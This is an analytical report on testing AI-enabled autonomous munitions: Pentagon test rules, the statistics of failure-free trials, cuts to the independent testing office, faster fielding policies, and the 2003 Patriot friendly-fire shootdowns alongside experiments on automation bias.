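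Testing should continue after the weapon enters service. When the maker retrains the software to find missile launchers, the directive requires new tests to check that critical safety features still work. The extent of these tests depends on what the update changes. Engineers divide a weapon's operation into states, such as flying to its area, searching or attacking. If the update adds a new state, such as following a moving vehicle, the testers may have to examine that state separately. If it changes how the munition passes from searching to attacking, the whole weapon may need another operational test. The directive leaves much of this to the central testing office, which therefore needs people who understand the update.

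Finally, the service that owns the munition has to monitor it in use. Under the manual, test organisations should make it possible to promptly detect data drift, which occurs when the camera's images in the field no longer resemble the program's training data. They must also support ways to alert operators, disengage the system or return to an earlier version of the software. Since the manufacturer may hold what testers need, the manual directs them to work with the program manager on contracts that give them access to training data, trained models and the developer's computing environment.

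### Why learned software is harder to test

Even a simple battlefield produces far too many situations to test them all. If eight conditions matter to the munition, such as light, weather, background and viewing angle, and each has five possible settings, there are 390,625 combinations. With combinatorial testing, one of the methods in the manual, testers can cover every pair of settings at least once in a few dozen well-chosen trials. But some errors appear only when three or four conditions coincide, and a machine-learning program may react to a feature that nobody thought to list, such as the shadow of a mast. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components, and that the methods and tools are still emerging.

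Combat also differs from the test data in ways that testers can't fully foresee. For example, a program trained on images of intact radars on an American range may later have to process images of burnt ones in a European village, taken with snow on the lens.

An enemy makes this worse by deliberately looking for the program's weaknesses. Suppose a certain pattern of netting makes the munition mistake a bus for a radar, and that this pattern appears in one test picture in 10,000. The testers would probably report a tiny error rate, but an enemy who discovers the weakness can put that netting on every bus near the front. SERC (2026), an American research centre for systems engineering, therefore recommends that testers deliberately search for inputs that disprove a system's safety assumptions, instead of relying on static performance scores. Such a search can expose a dangerous weakness quickly,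 but an enemy may still find one that the testers missed.

Frequent updates make old test evidence less useful. The paper *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* cites the Navy's update of its Aegis combat software at sea in 2024, and argues that such speed makes it more important to test updates quickly and confidently. Repeating the same training on learned software can also produce a slightly different program, which testers should plan for, according to the Pentagon's manual. Testers can rerun the software on thousands of stored pictures overnight, but they can't repeat a month of live flights after every update.

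The last difficulty is that systems that work well separately may cause problems when they interact. Another program might send the munition the coordinates of suspected radars, and the munition's designers might have assumed that a person had checked them. Or several munitions might attack together, and smoke from the first strike might change how the remaining vehicles look to the other munitions' sensors. The directive requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". This requirement is sensible but hard to write into a test plan, because the plan has to list in advance the behaviour to be tested.

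### What sixty clean trials can show

If the munition has the same probability *p* of an unintended engagement each time troops use it, and one use doesn't affect the next, the chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest plausible *p* after *n* trials without a failure, testers set this expression equal to 0.05, the conventional threshold below which a result is considered implausible, and solve for *p*. The answer is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

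| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a weapon failing once in 100 uses would do this well |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 55% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Practically zero |

A munition that attacks the wrong target once in 100 uses would, more often than not, complete sixty test flights without a failure. If the services then launched 2,000 of them, they could expect about 20 unintended engagements. Sixty trials without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of 4.9% on the failure rate, and a single failure raises it to about 7.7%. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Since the directive sets no maximum failure rate, testers can't use it to determine how many trials are enough.

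The calculation also rests on two assumptions that tend not to hold in war. The first is that the trials are independent. Sixty flights over the same dummy radar on the same clear afternoon are closer to one trial than to sixty, because software that handles a scene correctly once will usually handle it correctly again.

The calculation assumes that the testers drew their trials from the same mix of situations that the weapon will meet in war, so that *p* stays the same. This assumption fails when combat differs from the test. Suppose all sixty flights took place over open desert, but a third of wartime uses will take place near towns. The tests support a bound of about 5% for the desert but provide no evidence about towns. If the munition fails every time near a town, the overall failure rate could be as high as 37%. Another thousand desert flights would hardly improve that figure, and testers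 would learn more from ten flights near a mock town.

Simulation can supply a large number of test runs, but 3,000 simulated runs without a failure show only that the software fails less than about once in 1,000 runs of the simulator. To apply that result to war, the testers need evidence that the simulator gets the relevant things right, which they can collect by using it to predict the results of live flights and checking the predictions. Simulation is probably most useful for finding the situations in which the weapon comes closest to failing, so that the testers can use their few live flights to test those. They can then weight the results by how often they expect each situation in combat, though that partly depends on what the enemy does.

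The testing office (DOT&E) wants the Pentagon to invest in a credible synthetic range for autonomous systems, where real hardware and software can run in simulated conditions. It also warned in *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its annual report, that America's main rivals develop weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated, detailed models. Recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models, both validated by the intelligence agencies, to use in operational tests.

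Sequential testing, in which testers decide after each trial whether to continue, can also save time. A munition that fails once in twenty uses will on average show its first failure by the twentieth flight, so testers who planned 3,000 trials can stop early and send it back. They must fix the stopping rule in advance, because if they continue until the record looks good, a bad weapon will eventually have a lucky run. A sequential plan saves much less time when the weapon is good, because a few dozen flights without a failure can't show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, whatever the stopping rule. Testers can run fewer new trials by counting evidence from earlier stages or versions, but only if they can justify treating the old weapon and the new one as alike. Otherwise, a munition with monthly updates would need about 100 trials a day to support a claim of a failure rate below 1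 in 1,000 for each version.

### The office that checks the tests

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the order reduced the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the original posts were filled. The number of posts had recovered to 45 by January 2026. Press reports at the time of the order gave a smaller starting total of about 94 staff, falling to 46, including military personnel.

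Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support, which had involved 100 to 200 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025). Many worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. The break in the institute's contract disrupted access to that data for the office's remaining staff for about two months.

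Hegseth's reasons were cost and speed. In his memo, he described some of the office's work as redundant, non-essential and not required by law, and estimated the savings at $300 million a year. The Pentagon argued that the services and regional commands should be trusted more to equip their own forces. In *After DOT&E*, Jones (2025) presented the order as a chance to rethink testing and concentrate on the duties Congress had assigned. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, gave the cut more qualified support, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office added value but was burdensome, and that scaling back its expanded scope might make some sense.

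Other former officials objected. Greg Zacharias, once the office's chief scientist, predicted that the office would "unquestionably fail" at its mission. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under President Biden, argued that the people who build a weapon or manage its programme may not honestly report whether they tested it properly, and that the services' own test agencies may lack the influence to get a fault fixed. He added that AI and complex software would increase the need for the kind of experts the office was losing.

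A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Action officers, the staff who follow individual weapons, had more programmes to cover, some in fields they didn't know. By GAO's count, the oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of that fall reflects programmes that had finished testing, merged or ended, rather than a loss of scrutiny. The office removed others because it decided it no longer needed to oversee them.

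Two of the losses are particularly important for AI. Military Times reports gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, which includes jamming and much of the deception that could fool a learned system. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Its head had co-sponsored the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), a research project on how to test AI, autonomous and continuously changing systems.

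The auditors identified a risk of "undocumented" shortfalls, but they did not find a weapon that had reached troops with a fault that a larger office would have caught. Such a case would be hard to find because the shortfall would be undocumented. A weapon that leaves the oversight list must still go through the tests in Section 3 of the directive, but the service that wants the weapon plans and judges those tests without the central office's approval.

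The testing office's latest annual report, from March 2026, gives figures for weapons of every kind. The office judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, similar to earlier years. One cause it listed was a lack of operational testing before early fielding. Of the 11 systems it could assess, it rated four (36%) as operationally effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. Eleven systems are too few to show a decline. The office also lacked the data for a full assessment in ten of its 28 reports.

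The report's discussion of AI mostly covers what the Pentagon still needs. The office asked for more people with expertise in software integration and data analysis, so that testers could collect enough data to quantify the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. It also planned to study the recent cuts to the testing workforce across the Pentagon, which had already been made, to find out where expertise was missing.

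The public may also learn less from now on. In August 2026 members of the congressional armed services committees complained to Hegseth, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), that the annual reports had disappeared from the testing office's website. Responsible Statecraft found that the Pentagon had removed the pages linking to the reports, but that many of the documents were still available at their direct web addresses.

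### An audit that asked for earlier testing

In December 2025 GAO published a separate review of the Pentagon's test policies and found that they didn't consistently reflect four practices that successful companies use to develop products. These companies involve testers early, test repeatedly as the design changes, use digital twins and threads, and collect users' opinions throughout. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a product that engineers keep up to date with the real one, and a digital thread is the connected record of data about it from design to use.

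The review made 13 recommendations for revising policy in line with these practices. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, a news report on the review, says the rejected recommendation was that Navy test plans include agreements on how to obtain continuing feedback from users. According to Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon and the services had not carried out any of the 13 by the date of the lawmakers' letter in August 2026.

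The recommendations apply to weapons in general, but they fit AI well. An AI program needs new tests each time it is retrained, and its users are often the first to notice that it behaves strangely. Early involvement matters even more, because if testers arrive late, the developers may have already used all the good data for training and left none for an independent test. According to the same news report, major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from ten in 2019, and problems with testing contributed to the delays. Better testing could therefore make some weapons arrive sooner.

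### The drive for faster fielding

"We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Hegseth said in November 2025, according to Military Times. The Pentagon would accept more failed or imperfect purchases so that troops would not have to fight without new equipment. But a fault that nobody finds during acquisition becomes an operational risk.

The middle tier of acquisition lets prototyping and rapid-fielding efforts move faster by skipping many of the usual steps. In February 2026 the testing office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Its action officers told the auditors that the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. The directive on autonomy doesn't allow that for autonomous weapons, because its testing rules apply on every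 route, but the testing office will find it hard to notice a breach in a programme it doesn't oversee.

Defences against small drones show the new approach most clearly. ExecutiveGov describes a memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 to speed up their approval. If one service or agency has cleared a component, a use or a test result, others facing the same threat must use the existing records to approve it faster. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. When tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while the longer-term paperwork continues. Lawyers should complete their review of a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need.

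The memo also says commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Anyone who rejects a request must now sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a revised version of 5 November tells officials to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction". Under the revision, finished legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

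Much of this is sensible. A second test of the same jammer against the same drone in similar terrain adds little, and approvals for counter-drone equipment can involve separate offices for radio frequencies, networks, safety and law. But reused test data support a new decision only if the new use resembles the old one, and that assumption caused the trouble with the desert flights. A gun that picks out drones reliably over an empty range may do worse beside an airport, where birds, police helicopters and hobby drones share the sky. Facing "the same threat" isn't enough to make two situations alike, because the objects a weapon must avoid shooting matter as much as its targets.

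The ten-day period for legal review starts only when the lawyers have the required information, and they could reasonably refuse to start it without data on how often the system misidentifies aircraft. Ten days may be plenty for a net launcher, but a learned system may take longer because the lawyers first have to understand what the tests covered. A supervised weapon that defends a base against drones will often be exempt from senior review, which leaves the ordinary test record and the legal review as the main checks before troops use it.

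### Competitions and combat as tests

Project Agincourt takes a similar approach to autonomous weapons in general. Hegseth created it in a memo dated 30 September 2026 to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project aims for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The project's leaders wrote that if Congress doesn't pass legislation in time, the defense secretary can delegate authority he already has.

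In a 19 October letter quoted by MeriTalk, the project's leaders explained how they would choose what to buy: "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." They promised not to declare systems ready on paper. The letter gave no date for the start of operational testing.

Competitions are a good way to discard bad products, and soldiers who handle ten rival drones in a week will notice things that laboratory tests would miss. But competitions are less good at measuring how reliable the winner is. Suppose ten equally good drones each hit the target 80% of the time, and each gets ten attempts. There is about a two-in-three chance that at least one will score ten out of ten. The judges would pick that one and might well believe it was near-perfect, when its true hit rate is still 80%. They need a fresh set of trials after the competition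 to measure the winner's reliability. Judges who count hits may also overlook cases in which a drone should not have attacked.

According to the National Law Review, the Pentagon's portfolio manager for unmanned systems is the organisation to watch for developmental testing, while a joint task force for autonomous warfare would handle operational testing, training and deployment. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would create a similar command with operational test authority. Combining testing with deployment could mean that software problems reported by soldiers are fixed sooner. But it would also let an organisation whose purpose is rapid adoption decide whether a weapon is ready, which is much the same conflict of interest that led Congress to set up an independent testing office in 1983. The new test methods and test range that the Pentagon has been under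 orders to develop since June 2026 might help, but they wouldn't remove this conflict.

One argument for faster testing is that troops are in danger while they wait for a new weapon. Suppose drone attacks on a group of bases kill two people a month, and an imperfect defence would prevent half of these deaths. Six more months of testing would then mean six deaths that the defence could have prevented, so the delay would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than six. This seems unlikely for a jammer that occasionally fails to stop a drone. Drone designs also change quickly, so a slow and thorough test may measure performance against drones that are no longer in use.

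But the trade-off between fielding a weapon early and testing it further is different for one that could shoot down a friendly helicopter or fire into a town. Weighing speed against testing also leaves out who bears the risk. Soldiers suffer when a defence they rely on fails, but when a munition picks the wrong target, the victims may be civilians who gained nothing from its early fielding. The lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth recalled that the testing office exists because M16 rifles malfunctioned in soldiers' hands in Vietnam and that the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun later failed its tests. Those tests exposed the gun's faults before soldiers had to rely on it in combat.

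Combat tests weapons realistically, but the results are poorly recorded. On a test range, the testers know which objects were radars. After a strike in enemy territory, the military may be unable to tell whether a burnt vehicle was a radar or a lorry, and may record a munition that strayed and hit a farm as lost. Troops will notice that a weapon rarely hits anything long before they notice that it sometimes hits the wrong thing, so judging weapons by their combat performance is likely to favour aggressive systems over careful ones.

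Interim approval could answer part of this objection if it came with narrow limits on use, a duty to collect data and an expiry date that officials enforced. A base might use a new drone defence only against objects inside its fence, with an operator approving each shot, while testers compared the software's choices with the operator's. The trial would protect people immediately and produce evidence about the automatic mode before anyone turned it on. It would also need testers to analyse the results, and the central office now has fewer than half the civilian posts it had in May 2025.

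## The 2003 Patriot shootdowns and experiments on human supervision

Many defensive weapons are exempt from the Pentagon's senior review because an operator supervises them. That exemption makes sense only if operators catch the weapons' mistakes. The Patriot, a US Army air-defence system, provides some of the best evidence on whether they do. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. The batteries' software followed rules that programmers had written rather than rules learned from data, but the operators faced much the same task as someone supervising an AI system today.

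### Two modes of control

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control van where two soldiers watch a screen. The software tracks objects in the sky and classifies each as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or something else. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. In both modes, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

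In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot watches lower airspace, which is full of friendly aircraft, and its first operators were told not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews turned it on because ballistic missiles arrived too quickly for manual control. The Army was very pleased with the results and, by Hawley's account, became complacent.

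In 2003 the Patriots' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of these engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

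### The Tornado

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit an RAF Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British Board of Inquiry.

The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The crew saw a symbol showing such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic query to check whether the aircraft was friendly, but received no reply. The crew then fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

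The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the board. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the crew might have lost the radar and perhaps their own lives by waiting. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a later Army report, gives the decision time as less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals. The board's is probably the better guide to how long the crew could have waited, since the board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder.

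The American investigation found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, some commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone returned them to ready.

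On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Two Patriot batteries reported an incoming Iraqi ballistic missile to their command centre, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's reformatted copy of an NBC report. There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars placed close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" of missiles that didn't exist. The two reports may therefore have seemed to confirm each other independently when both came from the same interference.

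The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. In Hawley's account, the officer meant only to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, although nobody had decided to shoot at an aircraft, or arguably at anything. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the place where the missile should have been, and found White's jet.

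Hawley does not say how much time the soldiers had. Navy officials told White's father that his son had less than ten seconds after seeing the launches. The soldiers could have left the launchers on standby while they checked the track, or switched to semi-automatic mode before making them ready. They could also have aborted the missiles in flight. An Army board thought there was enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considers the board's view hindsight bias and the reprimand unwarranted, because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

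The public waited more than 20 months for the report on White's death. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the head of Central Command had asked for a review of its findings.

### What went wrong

The classification rules were too broad. Programmers had based the description of an anti-radiation missile on the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base fitted it. The Ministry of Defence summary says the rules should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Hawley's 2007 report describes a series of earlier operational tests in which Patriot had also misclassified tracks. The developers didn't fully correct the problem in later software, and crews weren't warned about it in training. Tighter rules might not have saved White, though, because the software had reported a missile that didn't exist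 rather than mistaken his jet for one.

Friend-or-foe identification also failed. The Tornado's transponder, which answers identification queries, had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The board believed that an answer to the encrypted query would have prevented the engagement. The coalition also used an unencrypted code as a second means of identification, but the battery had not loaded it. The Defense Science Board said the encrypted system performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's testing office, said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that joint tests had revealed communications problems in telling friend from foe as far back as the early 1990s.

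A reply to such a query is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it's hostile. The Tornado's crew had checked their switches and believed their own side could identify them. They had a procedure for flying home with a broken transponder, but could follow it only if they knew the transponder was broken.

The communications equipment for the battery that shot down the Tornado was still on its way from the United States, so the battery reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, and that the poor links may also have kept the battery from getting the missing code. The people who planned the aircraft return routes had not taken account of where the Patriots were or where their missiles could reach.

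The crews had trained on generic threats, with little practice on the particular threat from Iraq or on spotting false alarms. The Army's board of inquiry, which Hawley quotes, criticised "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley calls the result automation bias, but mostly blames the designers, trainers and commanders who encouraged it over two decades. The designers automated what they could and left the rest to operators, and the testers never checked whether operators could handle it.

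It is hard to say how much a more sceptical crew would have achieved. *Machine Failing* argues that even experienced operators could not have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information to overrule the software. This is persuasive when a crew has to identify a track, but less so for the Tornado, because the Patriot crew didn't need to work out what the aircraft was, and doubting the software for forty seconds might have been enough to prevent the shootdown.

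### Rare missiles in a crowded sky

Even without these faults, most of a good classifier's alarms can be false if there are few real missiles. Suppose that 1 radar track in 1,000 is hostile, and that the software is right 99% of the time on hostile and friendly tracks alike. Out of 100,000 tracks, it would sort them like this:

| | Hostile tracks | Friendly tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |
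| Software labels them hostile | 99 | 999 |
| Software labels them friendly | 1 | 98,901 |

The software raises 1,098 alarms, and only 99 of them, or 9%, are real. Written as a formula, the chance that an alarm is real is

(0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09.

An operator who has heard that the software is 99% accurate and therefore fires at every alarm would shoot at a friend about ten times out of eleven. The operator has mistaken the software's 99% recall for its precision, which is only 9%.

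In 2003 the imbalance was larger. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio the Defense Science Board rounds to 4,000 friendly objects for every enemy one. With the same 99% classifier, only about 2.4% of alarms would then be real. In a heavy missile attack in which half the tracks were hostile, the figure would be 99%. An operator could therefore have good reason to trust the software's alarms during a missile raid, but almost no reason to trust the same software, with the same settings, on a quiet night when the only traffic is returning aircraft. The board similarly said that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

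A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. Suppose 95% of friendly aircraft answer the friend-or-foe query, missiles never do, and the crew holds fire whenever it receives an answer. The 999 false alarms fall to about 50, and two-thirds of the remaining alarms are real. This is why the broken transponders mattered so much, and why a second Patriot radar may be a poor check on the first if the same interference can affect both.

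Patriot's real performance was far better than 99%. Its crews fired on friendly aircraft twice in 41,000 sorties, or about once in 20,000, although many of those flights probably never came near a battery. But US units made only 11 engagements in the whole war, so the two mistakes were 18% of the total. When enemy targets are this rare, even a tiny error rate can mean that a large share of shots are wrong.

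Rare errors are also hard to learn from. About 60 batteries operated for 30 days, with one wrong shot for every 900 days of a battery's operation. A typical crew could therefore serve for more than two years before the software led it to fire at a friendly aircraft, and its experience until then would suggest that the software was reliable. A general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

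### Experiments on correcting a machine

Accident reports can't show what the same crew would have done without the machine's advice, but researchers can test the effect of that advice in an experiment by randomly assigning who gets which advice.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion, described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured whether participants switched, and compared this with how much each person knew about AI and how much experience they had with it.

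People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and what the researchers had told them about the quality of the adviser also mattered. If soldiers behave similarly, a short familiarisation course could move operators from wariness to overconfidence and leave them there.

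Switching to the software's answer is usually sensible if the software is right more often than the person. The important question is whether people still switch when it is wrong. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested this more directly in 2024, in two experiments on simulated drone strikes. Participants saw a quick series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which group an unmarked target belonged to. After they chose, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases, which made their performance substantially worse.

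Such studies are good at isolating one cause. They show that ordinary people defer to a machine's opinion in a task that resembles target identification, and that the deference varies with what they know. They are much weaker evidence of how often a Patriot crew would fire at friendly aircraft. Participants risk nothing, haven't been awake for 20 hours, and don't have a commander on the radio or a missile apparently heading for them. They make many decisions in a few minutes and see errors often. A real operator may go years without seeing one, so a short survey hardly tests vigilance. Soldiers might do better than these volunteers because of their training, or worse because it taught them to trust the system.

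Operational tests come closer to combat. In 2006 an Army unit tested new Patriot software that was meant to correct many of the problems from Iraq. Hawley's team watched the unit prepare and warned that its training was going badly. During the test, friendly-fire engagements and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley's 2007 report. Three years after the shootdowns, soldiers using the actual equipment were making the same kinds of mistakes, although the test can't show how well the new software would have worked with better-trained crews. Hawley reported in 2017 that such incidents still occurred in tests of Patriot upgrades, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

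### Mistakes without the machine

People also shoot the wrong targets when software plays no part in the mistake. In 2003, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired a missile at it, damaging the radar but hurting nobody.

More recent cases involve fighter pilots. A Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. All six crew members ejected and survived. The US Air Force lost an F-16 near Iran on 4 December 2026, and *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reports that another American fighter is believed to have hit it.

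In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. The platoon's snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still argues that a person should make the decision to fire in close ground combat.

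These cases show that human decisions are not always safe. They don't show whether people or machines make fewer mistakes, because nobody has counted how often each correctly held fire. A fair comparison would give both the same targets and the same information. Human and machine errors may also spread differently, because a tired platoon leader makes one bad decision in one place, while an overly broad definition of a missile affects every battery that runs the same software.

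The clearest recent parallel to the Patriot cases occurred on 21 December 2024, when the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* decided, on bad information, to fire two missiles at American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. The first missile hit a jet after its two crew members had decided to eject, and the second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation. The data link between ships and aircraft and the friend-or-foe identification had both been failing for weeks. The ship's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the system listed the two jets as "unknown". After a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

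A Navy summary quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* also cites a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of its group. The causes are similar to those from 2003, except that the earlier list also included the software's classification rules. A human decision still gave little protection when the people making it couldn't tell where their own aircraft were.

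### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best-supported remedies reduce the number of false alarms that reach the operator. The British board found that a working transponder would have prevented the Tornado's loss. Its reviewers recommended that every aircraft check its transponder with a controller after take-off, and that cockpit warnings cover every kind of transponder failure. Tighter classification rules have similar support, but rules based on the known Iraqi threat could miss a missile that Iraq had acquired secretly. Someone therefore has to keep the rules up to date and decide how much of that risk to accept.

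Slower modes have a mixed record. Putting the launchers on standby was meant to give crews time to think, but the automatic mode kept running, and it was easy to forget that bringing the launchers to ready would let it fire. The Army later added Weapon Safe, a feature that requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. *Not by widgets alone*, Hawley's 2011 article in Armed Forces Journal, presents it as a better version of the same idea. Weapon Safe removes the fault that killed White, because an order to get ready would no longer fire a missile. Hawley gives no figures on whether crews with Weapon Safe make fewer wrong decisions. It would also have done little for the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down did decide to fire. Requiring consent has the same limit when software recommends targets, since a person can still approve a wrong one.

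After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force went further and forbade Patriots to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriots shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but they fired nothing at all, and Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles for them to stop, so the war never tested the rule in the situation where it would be dangerous. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to ask permission. In 1991, 28 American soldiers died when a Patriot failed to stop a missile at Dhahran, a failure that *Machine Failing* traces to a software timing error. A rule that prevents every wrong shot by preventing most shots could lead to similar deaths.

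Most of the evidence on interfaces concerns the harm done by bad ones. Hawley recalled that one early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. *Machine Failing* argues that developers should involve operators from the start, when a design is still easy to change. The argument is sound, but its main example of success is a flight-planning program used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, and planning flights is very different from a missile crew's one-minute decision.

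There is some direct evidence on training, though not much after 20 years. Hawley's team and the Army's air-defence school ran a demonstration with soldiers from a working Patriot unit, replacing drills with repeated practice on hard cases under expert instructors. According to Armed Forces Journal, the training performed well and soldiers responded well to it. However, the people who reported these results had also designed the training, and they gave no error rates. The Army then bought more training equipment and largely ignored the new method. By 2017 it was teaching crews to question the software's classifications and using incidents like those of 2003 as exercises. But it had not made the training much longer, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became expert.

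Hawley was at first somewhat optimistic about automation. After 35 years with Patriot, he doubted that people, however well trained, could reliably watch a nearly autonomous system for long periods and step in at the right moment. He still supports high automation against attacks by many missiles at once, because they would overwhelm a crew that tried to approve each shot.

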